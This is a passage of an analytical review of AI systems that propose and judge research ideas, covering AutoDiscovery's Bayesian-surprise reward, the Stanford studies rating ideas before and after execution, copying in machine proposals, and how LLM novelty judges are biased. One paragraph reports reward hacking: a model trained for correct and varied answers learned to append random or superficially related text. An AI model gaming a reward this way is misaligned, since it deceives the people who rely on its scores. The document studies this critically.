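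The OMNI paper acknowledges that the argument also applies to the language model's own verdicts. It expects that "any model will have pathologies uncovered" once a system optimises against it. If someone trained a task generator to produce tasks that the language model called interesting, the model's verdicts might stop being a good guide. The paper proposes to keep updating the model with human feedback.

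Neither OMNI nor OMNI-EPIC tests this prediction. The agents receive rewards for completing tasks, not for making them interesting, and the language models that propose tasks do not train on the judge's verdicts. OMNI-EPIC does discard rejected tasks, but this puts much less pressure on the judge than repeatedly training a generator to satisfy it. The good results therefore show that the judge is useful as a filter, but not how it would perform as a training objective.

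*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes giving such judgments a larger role, in a system that designs and runs psychology experiments. A language model would judge how interesting each result is and suggest what to study next.

A model can learn to game a simpler filter during training. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded a model for correct answers to school mathematics problems and for varied responses. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add random text, which made its responses more varied. The researchers tried to reduce the reward for irrelevant differences by multiplying the diversity reward by a measure of how closely the response matched the question. The model then added random text that was superficially related to the question. The problem did not occur when a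 reward model scored the whole response instead of just the final answer, which suggests that a judge that reads the whole response may be harder to game.

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) comes closer to directly testing a language model's judgments of what is interesting. In one experiment, a search for scientific hypotheses used the model's interestingness ratings as its reward, and people then rated the hypotheses it found.

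## AutoDiscovery: surprise as the reward for automated data analysis

AutoDiscovery starts with a dataset and no research question, proposes hypotheses about the data, and tests them by writing and running code. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst developed it. It rewards *Bayesian surprise*, which measures how much the results of an analysis change a language model's belief in a hypothesis. The researchers decided against using a model's ratings of interestingness as the main reward because even scientists often disagree about what is interesting. The paper also cites earlier research in which surprising work tended to have more scientific impact.

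### How a hypothesis earns a reward

Each test has five steps:

1. One language model proposes an analysis and another predicts what it will show. This prediction is the hypothesis.
2. The system asks a model n times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it any results, and counts the "true" answers, k₁. With GPT-4o, n was 30.
3. Other models write Python code for the analysis, interpret the output, and check whether the code followed the plan.
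4. The system shows the results to the model, asks the same question n more times, and counts the "true" answers again, k₂.
5. The system converts the counts into beliefs and scores the change.

The system represents each belief as a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is as the probability that the data support the hypothesis:

before: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

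after: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two curves:

BS = ∫ p_after(θ) × ln(p_after(θ) / p_before(θ)) dθ

The average belief is (1 + k₁)/(2 + n) before the results and (1 + k₁ + k₂)/(2 + 2n) afterwards. The original system counted a result as a surprise only if this average crossed or reached 0.5.

The second curve includes the earlier answers because a model tends to drop its previous belief when it reads new evidence. The developers asked GPT-4o whether health strongly predicts lifespan, and its average belief was 0.96. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, as if it had started with no opinion. Combining both sets of answers gave 0.74.

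The counts below are invented, with n = 30.

| Hypothesis | "True" before | "True" after | Average belief before | Average belief after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 1 |
| B | 16 | 12 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 |
| C | 16 | 30 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0 |

The Bayesian surprise for A is about 7.6 nats (10.9 bits), but the original search used only the 1 or 0 in the last column. B therefore earns as much as A even though its belief barely changes, and C earns nothing despite a much larger change than B's. In February 2026 the developers switched to a reward proportional to the change in average belief. They also replaced the true-or-false question with five options, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because forcing a choice exaggerates moderate beliefs.

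Thirty answers from one model about one analysis are not independent evidence. The curve narrows as the system collects more answers, whether the dataset covers 80 patients or 80,000. A setting now controls how much weight the evidence gets, but users have to choose its value themselves.

### How surprise steers the search

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the results along its branch. To choose where to continue, the original version scored a branch as

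S/N + C × √(2 ln N_parent / N)

where S is the number of surprises in the branch, N is the number of tests there, N_parent is the number of tests in the larger branch it belongs to, and C sets how strongly the search favours less-explored branches. Suppose C is 1 and N_parent is 100. A branch with 8 surprises in 20 tests scores 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.08, while one with no surprises in 2 tests scores 2.15, so the search tries the neglected branch next.

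With a budget of 500 hypotheses per dataset, AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more surprises than four other methods across 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science. It came first on 17 of them. Two of the alternatives did not use surprise to choose the next hypothesis. One generated each hypothesis independently, and the other followed a single line of inquiry. The remaining two were tree searches that concentrated more heavily than AutoDiscovery does on branches that had already produced surprises. When o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, replaced GPT-4o, AutoDiscovery did no better than the greedy tree search, which sets C to 0.

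These results show that the search is good at finding what surprises the model. Whether the surprises are worth anything is a separate question.

### Did people share the surprise?

To find out, the developers ran the search with AutoDiscovery's own surprise reward and with three others, which came from asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. They then asked people with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field to rate the resulting hypotheses, with three raters for each.

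| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interest rating (0–1) | Usefulness rating (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked about surprise | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked about interest | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked about usefulness | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Bayesian surprise was much better at finding hypotheses that surprised people, but they found those hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the others. The developers conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to be good rewards. The results are also some evidence that a search can become much better at surprising people without finding anything they value more.

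The 67% figure has limits too. The paper calls the raters domain experts, but the recruitment criteria required only a degree in a broad field such as engineering or natural science. Raters who said they knew the dataset and its field well shared the surprise 62% of the time. The median rater spent about 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses.

Raters reported how strongly they believed each hypothesis, but the listed survey questions do not include a second rating of that belief after raters see the results. Human surprise therefore appears to mean that a rater's expectation differed from AutoDiscovery's finding. If so, a rater would count as surprised even when the finding was wrong.

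### Earning the same surprise twice

The original system starts every test from the model's initial beliefs and ignores what earlier tests found. If one analysis shows, contrary to those beliefs, that larger fish evolve more slowly, a second analysis of the same pattern in a single river basin can earn the surprise reward again. The ideal knowledge-seeking agent would not earn this second reward, because it keeps all its earlier evidence.

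Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured this problem in five of the datasets. Runs of 200 tests produced an average of 85.1 surprises, defined as belief changes of at least 0.3. When the researchers showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its initial belief, the average fell by 31.8, or about 37%. This is a net decrease, because the earlier findings eliminated 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number.

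Experts in neuroscience and social science gave this result some support. They judged that earlier findings would have been informative about 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

Rewarding only the surprises that remained after the model had seen earlier findings did not produce more of them. The reward affected which branch the search extended, but the system still picked at random from the hypotheses on that branch. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also changed how the system picks a hypothesis. The new version discards near-duplicates and hypotheses that earlier findings already help to settle, then picks the one least similar to what it has tested. It found about 31% more such surprises in runs of 500 tests. However, the same model helped to filter the hypotheses and score the results, so the gain may partly reflect that model's judgments.

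The researchers acknowledge that this approach may also discard hypotheses worth testing again with stronger or conflicting evidence. Repeating a test on new data is one of the main ways to expose a false finding, so a system that penalises all repetition could make its errors harder to detect.

### Faulty analyses

A coding mistake can produce a result that contradicts a correct belief and earns a reward for surprise. AutoDiscovery has several checks against this. The programming model gets up to six attempts to produce working code, a second model looks for errors in the output, and a third compares the analysis with the plan and can request one revision. Users can also inspect the code.

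Members of the research team examined 175 analyses from one dataset and judged that 98% had followed their plans faithfully. At that rate, a run of 500 tests would include 10 faulty analyses. Even if all 10 produced surprises, they would make up only 5% of a total of 200 surprises. Coding mistakes therefore seem unlikely to explain most surprises in that dataset, although other datasets may be harder to analyse.

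The developers did document other faults. The models occasionally used variables that were not in the dataset, despite instructions not to, and they warn that this could produce spurious findings. Very long outputs could also disrupt later steps, and one analysis printed the same warning more than 66,000 times.

Code can also faithfully implement a plan that uses the wrong statistical test. *Fisher-R1* (2026) found that language-model agents may make subtle inference errors even on well-defined hypothesis tests.

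### Chance findings among many tests

If a researcher tests 500 nonexistent relationships with a 5% false-positive rate, about 25 will appear real by chance. A reward for surprise makes this problem worse because it favours results that contradict the model's existing knowledge.

Suppose a run tests 400 relationships that the model correctly predicts are absent, and 20 real ones that it wrongly predicts are absent. With a 5% false-positive rate, 20 of the 400 will look real. If the tests detect 80% of real relationships, they will find 16 of the 20. That makes 36 surprises, 20 of them false. The most reliable findings, real relationships that the model already predicted, get no reward.

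The tree search could then build on a false surprise. A chance pattern in a dataset will often reappear when the system tests a closely related hypothesis on the same rows, so several results may seem to support each other even though they all come from that one pattern.

Weak tests can produce the opposite error. If a relationship is real but the test has only a 50% chance of detecting it, a model that correctly predicts the relationship will get a negative result half the time. One example in the paper tests for an interaction between education and brain pathology in data from just 80 people. The paper reports that more surprises lowered a belief than raised one, but not how many came from tests too weak to detect a real effect.

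The paper does not describe correcting for the total number of hypotheses in a run or setting aside data to confirm the findings. The design creates a risk that some surprises are chance findings, but the size of that risk in AutoDiscovery is unknown because the evaluation doesn't measure what share of surprises are due to chance.

Experiments with other systems suggest the risk is real. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) removed the true effect from 240 experiments and had eleven language models try different statistical adjustments over ten rounds. When the models could see the results on the full data as they searched, they reported a false effect in 9.6–12.5% of experiments, instead of the expected 5%. When they had to choose each adjustment before seeing the next batch of data, the rate was 5.4–7.9%. AutoDiscovery tests many hypotheses rather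 than repeatedly adjusting one analysis, but it also searches for results on data it has already seen.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) tested systems on artificial datasets whose true causes the researchers knew. Only 47% of the distinct claims made by the best system, which was not AutoDiscovery, were correct. The test was strict, since a causal claim also failed if it misstated the size of the effect by more than 10%. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that data-analysis agents can produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them, and recommends using the agents to try to disprove hypotheses.

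### What scientists found when they used it

By late May 2026, researchers had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses with the public version, according to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026). Fabio Favoretto, a marine ecologist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that generating many hypotheses for users to evaluate thoroughly was "extremely powerful".

Ten student teams at the University of Washington used the system in spring 2026. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes one team that worked with 24,000 simulated configurations of a nuclear reactor. About half of the system's hypotheses were illogical, and none were worth pursuing. The team thought the simulated numbers had distorted the surprise score, because the model's expectations came from real measurements. On real reactor data, the system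 produced about 15 possible leads. Another team found that routine diagnostic tests might make batteries age faster, but had only a correlation to support this.

The most detailed report is *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, in which Majumder, Linak and colleagues applied AutoDiscovery to records from 1,097 patients. A first run tested 100 hypotheses without expert guidance. It increased the model's belief in 27 of them, but the researchers judged none clinically useful.

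An oncologist then spent about four hours commenting on these hypotheses, and a second run, guided by those comments, tested 500 more. It classed 108 as positive, though many reflected biology that the researchers already expected. The researchers focused on the 13 with the largest increases in belief and pursued the third on the list, which was that two genes linked to immune activity are more active in lobular breast cancer than in ductal breast cancer, the more common type. The second run was five times as large as the first, so comparing them does not show how much of the improvement came from the oncologist's comments.

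The researchers checked this finding in a separate group of 74 lobular and 696 ductal cancers. Both genes were slightly more active in the lobular cancers, with median activity of 5.54 versus 5.48 for one gene and 5.51 versus 5.45 for the other. The researchers also found more of the relevant immune cells in 12 lobular tumours than in healthy breast tissue. This comparison supports the idea that lobular tumours can attract an immune response, but it does not test whether the response is stronger than in ductal tumours. Majumder and colleagues did not have the resources to check every surprising hypothesis and expect some to be wrong.

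The finding was also less new than the model's surprise suggested. *Invasive lobular and ductal breast carcinoma differ in immune response* (2018) had already compared the two cancers using the same two patient datasets. *Higher Immune Response in ILC vs. IDC in ER+/HER2- BC* (2025) reported a stronger immune response in lobular cancer for the largest group of patients. The model's low initial belief was therefore partly due to gaps in its information about existing research.

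## Research ideas rated before and after they were carried out

AutoDiscovery can test each hypothesis immediately because the data already exist. Most research ideas take weeks or months to test, so people usually have to choose between them based on written proposals. Two linked studies from Stanford University compared ratings of ideas before and after they were carried out. In the first, experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In the second, researchers carried out some of the ideas, and the model's lead disappeared.

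### How people and a model produced the ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, including 24 who did both. Every idea had to propose a new way of prompting a language model, on one of seven topics such as coding, mathematics or factual accuracy.

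The writers had ten days and received $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best ideas. For each human idea, the researchers generated a machine idea on the same topic. All the ideas followed one template, and a language model edited them into a uniform style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human ideas from the machine ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

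The machine ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, which generated far more of them than the study needed:

1. The model searched for up to 120 papers on the topic and ranked them by relevance and interest.
2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, about half of them with ten of these papers in its prompt.
3. A program discarded ideas whose text was too similar to that of an earlier one. This left about 200, or 5%.
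4. The model expanded these into full proposals. It then rejected any that it judged equivalent to an existing paper or too demanding for a university laboratory, which removed only about 1%.
5. It compared the proposals in pairs over five rounds, and those with the most wins entered the study.

The model picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time when tested on pairs of accepted and rejected conference papers. Because that leaves many errors, the researchers added a third group of 49 machine-generated ideas that Si chose by hand. Only 17 of these were also among the model's choices.

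The comparison is uneven because the machine ideas were selected as the best from about 200 candidates per topic, while each person submitted a single idea. The human ideas were also fairly ordinary for the researchers who wrote them. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average the writers placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

### The model's lead in novelty

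The reviewers did not know where each idea came from. They wrote 298 reviews, spending about half an hour on each, and scored the ideas from 1 to 10.

| Score | Human ideas | Machine ideas, chosen by the model | Machine ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
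| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the researchers counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. On the review form, a 5 for novelty meant an idea was not different enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant it probably was different enough. The average machine idea scored between 5 and 6.

The overall score correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers also rarely agreed much more than chance would predict. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and compared how they sorted the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at a major conference agreed 71.9% of the time. The best automated judge agreed with the human reviewers of the ideas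 53.3% of the time.

Later comparisons disagree. In *AInstein* (2025), a blind comparison with a sample of only 20, experts judged language models' solutions more original than published ones and saw no significant difference in feasibility. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI proposals scored below 2026 papers on every measure of quality, by 20 points for expected success but only 4 for presentation. Both compared AI output with published work, so the choice of comparison group alone does not explain the disagreement.

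### The scores after 100 hours of work

The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the machine ideas. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from them without learning its source. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, then submitted their code and a four-page paper. Fifty-eight experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the results.

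| Score | Human ideas: before | After | Change | Machine ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The machine ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the ideas were carried out, and lower on all four afterwards. The machine ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure.

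There is less evidence that the human ideas were better in the end. The human projects scored significantly higher on everything except novelty when each review is counted separately, but none of the final differences is significant under the more cautious method of counting each project once. Neither group did well, since an overall score of 4 meant rejection from a major conference.

Luck in the first ratings might explain a little of the fall in the machine ideas' scores. The 24 in the follow-up had initially scored higher than the model's full set of 49, but by about half a point at most. The review form had also changed. Reviewers of the proposals compared them with papers from before July 2024, while reviewers of the finished projects could count papers up to December. The later cutoff could make any idea look less new, but the human ideas' novelty scores barely fell.

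### What reviewers could not see in a proposal

Reviewers of the proposals often scored what a project would be worth if it succeeded. One predicted a solid paper, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". When results were available, almost all reviewers took them into account. One gave a low overall score to an AI-generated idea for making models more empathetic because it worked little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measures of success and heavy computing requirements, which proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

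Researchers dropped the planned human evaluation from six machine ideas when they carried them out, but from no human ideas. One of the six proposals included ratings by native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language-model judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Leaving out the six ideas did not change the main result.

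The early scores barely predicted the later ones. For the machine ideas, the correlation between scores before and after the work was −0.02 for novelty, −0.32 for excitement, 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.09 overall. For the human ideas, all four correlations were between −0.09 and 0.21. These samples are too small to rule out a modest relationship. With 24 projects, an observed correlation near zero is compatible with a true one from about −0.4 to 0.4, and disagreement between reviewers pushes any correlation towards zero.

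Si and colleagues compared each score only with the same score after the idea was carried out. They do not report whether the ideas first rated most novel became the best projects, which would test more directly whether novelty is a good proxy for research value. Their results also come from a single field and from prompting projects that one person could finish in three months. Results may differ for ideas that need large-scale data collection, new models or laboratory work.

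### Familiar methods under new names

A reviewer may also rate an idea as highly novel because they do not know the earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that machine-written research contained copied ideas and to look for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals from a smaller version of the Stanford system, four machine proposals that the Stanford team had published as examples, and ten papers by another system, the AI Scientist.

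The experts gave a 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 if much of it combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier works' authors, who confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The total rises to 18 (36%) if it includes scores that could not be confirmed because those authors could not be reached. None of the documents acknowledged its source.

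Two of the four published Stanford examples were among the confirmed cases. One proposed to estimate a model's confidence using a "resonance graph", which corresponded to a "weighted adjacency matrix" in a 2023 paper. The Stanford reviewers had given the proposal an average overall score of 6, just above a major conference's acceptance threshold.

Telling experts to expect copying may have led them to overestimate it, and in four cases the original authors lowered the score by at least two points. More importantly, the experts did not search human proposals for copying in the same way, so the 24% figure can't show that machines copy more than people do, or how much of the model's lead in novelty came from copying. The findings still show that a reworded method can pass as new when reviewers are not looking for its source.

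Automatic detectors were poor at finding the sources. To test them, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o turn 480 existing papers into disguised proposals. Two language models tried to detect the copying under three conditions:

| Detector | Given the source paper | Searching the literature | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 51.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 68.5% | 32.7% |

The models could usually recognise a copy when given the original, but often failed to find the original themselves. In a smaller test of 36 proposals, neither OpenScholar, an academic search system, nor Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught any. Every proposal in these tests was a copy, so they did not measure how often the detectors would wrongly flag original work. The Stanford system checked novelty with a similar literature search, which may be one reason it rejected so few proposals.

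### Choosing ideas before testing them

Unusual ideas can still be good despite these failures. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six recent models propose 415 small experiments based on seven new papers. Kanke obtained results for 412, including those the models had ranked last. Experiments that went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way were sound, valuable and new at least as often as the others, but they were less likely to pass the threshold that the proposing model had set in advance.

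The models had only limited skill at choosing among their own proposals. Their top choice was the one auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but picking the experiment the model had written first worked about as well as using its top choice. Language models made all of these judgments, and the study had no human comparison group.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, needed no judge because they used two complete tables of experimental results. NAS-Bench-201 gives the accuracy of every design in a family of small image-recognition networks, and HPOBench covers 30,000 combinations of settings for training a network. Each hypothesis claimed that a certain change would help more, or less, under a certain condition. Of the 1,740 possible claims about NAS-Bench-201, 198 were true. Yang and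 Shi pre-registered their main tests, writing down the criteria before running them.

In the main test, Claude Sonnet wrote 30 claims about NAS-Bench-201 and then kept ten. It was told to keep claims it considered at least 55% likely but expected other models to rate below 50%. Over 24 runs, 83% of the selected claims were true, compared with 79% when Sonnet wrote only ten claims. The difference is about ten claims in 240, and the pre-registered criterion required only that the share of true claims not fall too far.

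The clearer benefit was that the true claims were less predictable. Yang and Shi measured this with a score they call excess truth:

R = Σ (T − π)

T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the probability that a panel of other models assigned to the claim, adjusted to fit the known results. If π is 0.3, a true claim adds 0.7 to R and a false one subtracts 0.3. Selection raised R from 1.10 to 2.87 per run. When Sonnet instead kept the ten claims it considered most likely, 82% were true but R did not improve.

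This is evidence that selection can favour less expected claims without making the selected claims less reliable, but the gain depended on a few claims that kept recurring. The gain in the main comparison almost disappeared without the ten claims that contributed most. After allowing for the repetition, Yang and Shi still found a significant gain relative to the panel's expectations, but not relative to Sonnet's own. Sonnet also may not have followed the rule, because the claims it kept were not the ones it rated as likely when asked separately. When Yang and Shi applied the rule to claims from GPT-6 Astra, it did better on NAS-Bench-201 than choosing the most likely claims, but not on HPOBench.

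Yang and Shi got a very different result when they had a model revise the instructions for generating claims to raise a language-model judge's combined score for novelty and quality. The judge's scores rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46–68% across three generating models and both sets of results. For Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, it fell from 79% to 43%. The revised instructions banned two kinds of claim as too obvious to experts, and these were the kinds most often true. The ban does not explain the whole decline, because on HPOBench the new claims were also less accurate than earlier claims of the same kind. These results come from a single optimisation run, so they do not show how often optimising for a judge has this effect.

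## Language-model judges of novelty: what their scores respond to

When Yang and Shi had a model optimise its instructions against a language-model judge, the judge's scores rose but fewer of the claims were true. In 2026, several research groups tested such judges more directly by comparing their novelty scores with experts' opinions.

### Experts and judges disagree about research questions

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, studied research questions instead of full ideas, because a question's novelty doesn't depend on whether a particular method would answer it. Their collection, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that language models reconstructed from 746 well-cited computer-science papers. People checked a sample of 50 and agreed that each paper addressed its question.

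Several models then read the earlier work that each paper built on, looked for gaps in it and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored these questions and the published one from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap. In 50 cases, two experts also compared the published question with GPT-5.5's best one for non-obviousness, without knowing which was which.

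| Evaluator | Preferred the published question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The two experts reached the same verdict in 60% of cases, while an expert and a judge agreed in only 22–40%.

The judges' preference for GPT-5.5 is less striking than it looks, because each comparison used the highest score among its five questions but the score of only one published question. If a judge scored at random without ties, one of GPT-5.5's questions would come first five times out of six (83%). Ties are common on such a short scale, however. If the judge picked 1, 2 or 3 at random for each question, GPT-5.5 would win 62% of cases, tie 33% and lose 5%. DeepSeek's results favoured GPT-5.5 less than this random scoring would.

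The experts apparently compared the published question with just one selected question, so this arithmetic does not apply to their verdicts. They preferred the published question even though GPT-5.5 had five attempts at beating it. Their disagreement with the judges is therefore better evidence against the judges than the 82% figure alone.

The scores also changed when Gemini saw the questions side by side. Across the whole collection, GPT-5.5 beat the published question in 44.5% of cases when Gemini scored each question separately, and in 79.3% when it scored them together. Both figures use the best of five attempts, so the number of attempts does not explain the rise. For DeepSeek, the figure rose from 43.3% to 53.3%.

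The judges may also have seen some of the published papers in training, which might make the questions from those papers look less new. The experts could have recognised some of the papers too.

### Gap language and narrow questions

The experts said that many machine-written questions imitated the form of a research gap without being very original. Sinhahajari and colleagues suggest that the language-model judges may reward this "surface gap language". A question such as "How can method X handle condition Y, which earlier work has overlooked?" sounds like a contribution whatever X and Y are.

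GPT-5.5's best questions averaged 2.98 out of 3 for addressing a gap, compared with 1.98 for the published questions. However, GPT-5.5 had been instructed to find gaps and base its questions on them, so its high score may partly reflect following those instructions. The researchers did not test whether adding gap language to a question raises its score.

The experts also found many of GPT-5.5's questions narrow. Some looked like a small change to one of the background papers rather than the start of a broader line of research. A measure of text similarity did not detect this, because the published questions were slightly closer to the background papers than GPT-5.5's. A novelty reward based on distance from those papers would have favoured GPT-5.5's narrower questions.

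The judges could recognise narrowness when asked about it directly. They rated the published question as less tied to a single source in 82% and 90% of the 50 cases, even though GPT-5.5 again had the advantage of five attempts. Sinhahajari and colleagues report that these ratings agreed with the experts' verdicts on non-obviousness in up to 76% of cases, and conclude that judges overlook narrowness when they score novelty.

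The link is weaker than that figure suggests. Expert 1 and the judges' narrowness ratings both favoured the published question most of the time, so chance alone would make them agree in about 66% of cases with Gemini and 71% with DeepSeek. They actually agreed in 72% and 76%. For Expert 2, agreement was slightly below chance.

In another test, the researchers removed instructions that had restricted the kinds of questions a model could write. Gemini's questions became much broader. Their average narrowness score fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as the published questions. When Gemini judged these broader questions, their originality score also fell, from 2.39 to 1.90. The experts still preferred the published question in 62% and 56% of 50 new cases. The new instructions may have changed the questions in other ways too, so the lower originality scores may not be due to breadth alone.

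### Judges that rarely give low scores

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences to rate hypotheses that language models had proposed for the puzzles in their own papers. This produced 25,139 usable sets of ratings, each covering a hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and whether the scientist would pursue it.

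Three judge models scored hypotheses using the same instructions. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure. At 0.35, one set of scores accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the scientists' ratings, which no judge could predict.

The judges put nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the nine-point scale, while the scientists gave weak ones low scores. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

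The judges also rated the machines' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the machines' hypotheses an average score of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. These are averages, so the best-of-five problem does not arise. But the scientists rated only the machines' hypotheses, so we can't tell from the survey whether experts would have seen the same difference. The judges also read a summary of the problem taken from the authors' paper, which may have made the authors' hypothesis look like the expected answer.

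Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, also found that language models tend not to give low scores. Their RINoBench collection contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. They converted the reviewers' novelty scores into grades from 1 ("not novel") to 5, then asked seven language models to grade 277 of the ideas. None of the models correctly identified any of the 15 ideas graded 1.

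The models mostly chose 3 or 4. GPT-5 and o3 came closest to the reviewers, with an average error of 0.93 grades. Giving every idea a 3 would have done better, with an average error of 0.86.

The models' explanations matched the reviewers' much more closely than their grades did. They included most of the reviewers' points about what was new and what already existed, and rarely invented facts. A judge can therefore give a convincing explanation with an inaccurate score. This comparison also relied on language models, which merged the reviewers' comments into one explanation and then checked how many of its points appeared in the judge's explanation.

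### One change of prompt and 86 changed verdicts

A judge's verdict can also depend on the wording of the request. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* with 154 ICLR 2026 abstracts that reviewers had praised for originality. They paired each with either a rejected submission whose reviewers had disputed its originality or an abstract that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single attempt. They assumed the machine-written abstracts were the less novel in their pairs.

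Each judge saw every pair six times, three in each order, and the idea it chose more often counted as its answer. One prompt told the judge that reviewers for a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked it to identify the novel one. Another didn't mention the reviewers and only asked which idea was novel. The table shows the percentage of pairs each judge got right, with ties counting as half.

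| Judge | Two human ideas, reviewers mentioned | Two human ideas, not mentioned | Human and machine idea, reviewers mentioned | Human and machine idea, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.8 | 75.6 | 66.2 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.2 | 79.9 | 95.5 | 77.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1 | 75.6 | 100.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 84.4 | 78.2 |
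| GPT-5.4 | 85.4 | 78.2 | 94.8 | 45.8 |

All the judges did worse when the prompt did not mention reviewers, and GPT-5.4 changed the most. If ties count as errors, its accuracy on pairs with a machine idea fell from 93.5% to 40.9%.

The accuracy figures depend on the labels, and the assumption about machine ideas behind them could be wrong for some pairs. GPT-5.4 matched the label on 144 of the 154 pairs with one prompt and on 63 with the other. Its verdict changed between the prompts on 86 pairs, and that count would be the same even if every label were wrong.

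The two prompts are not quite equivalent, though. Mentioning reviewers may lead a judge to look for the abstract that most resembles a successful conference paper. Compared with the researchers' standard prompt, which defines novelty in detail, the prompt that mentions reviewers changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points on pairs of human ideas but raised it by 7 to 23 points on pairs that included a machine idea. We would expect this if the prompt helped judges spot the human-written paper rather than assess novelty.

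Sternlicht and colleagues tried to remove differences in style by having a model rewrite every abstract as a short plan consisting of a purpose and a mechanism. GPT-5.4's gap between the two prompts then grew to 68 points, so the style of the original abstracts does not explain it. The content may still have revealed which ideas came from a machine, since a vague combination of standard methods is still vague after rewriting.

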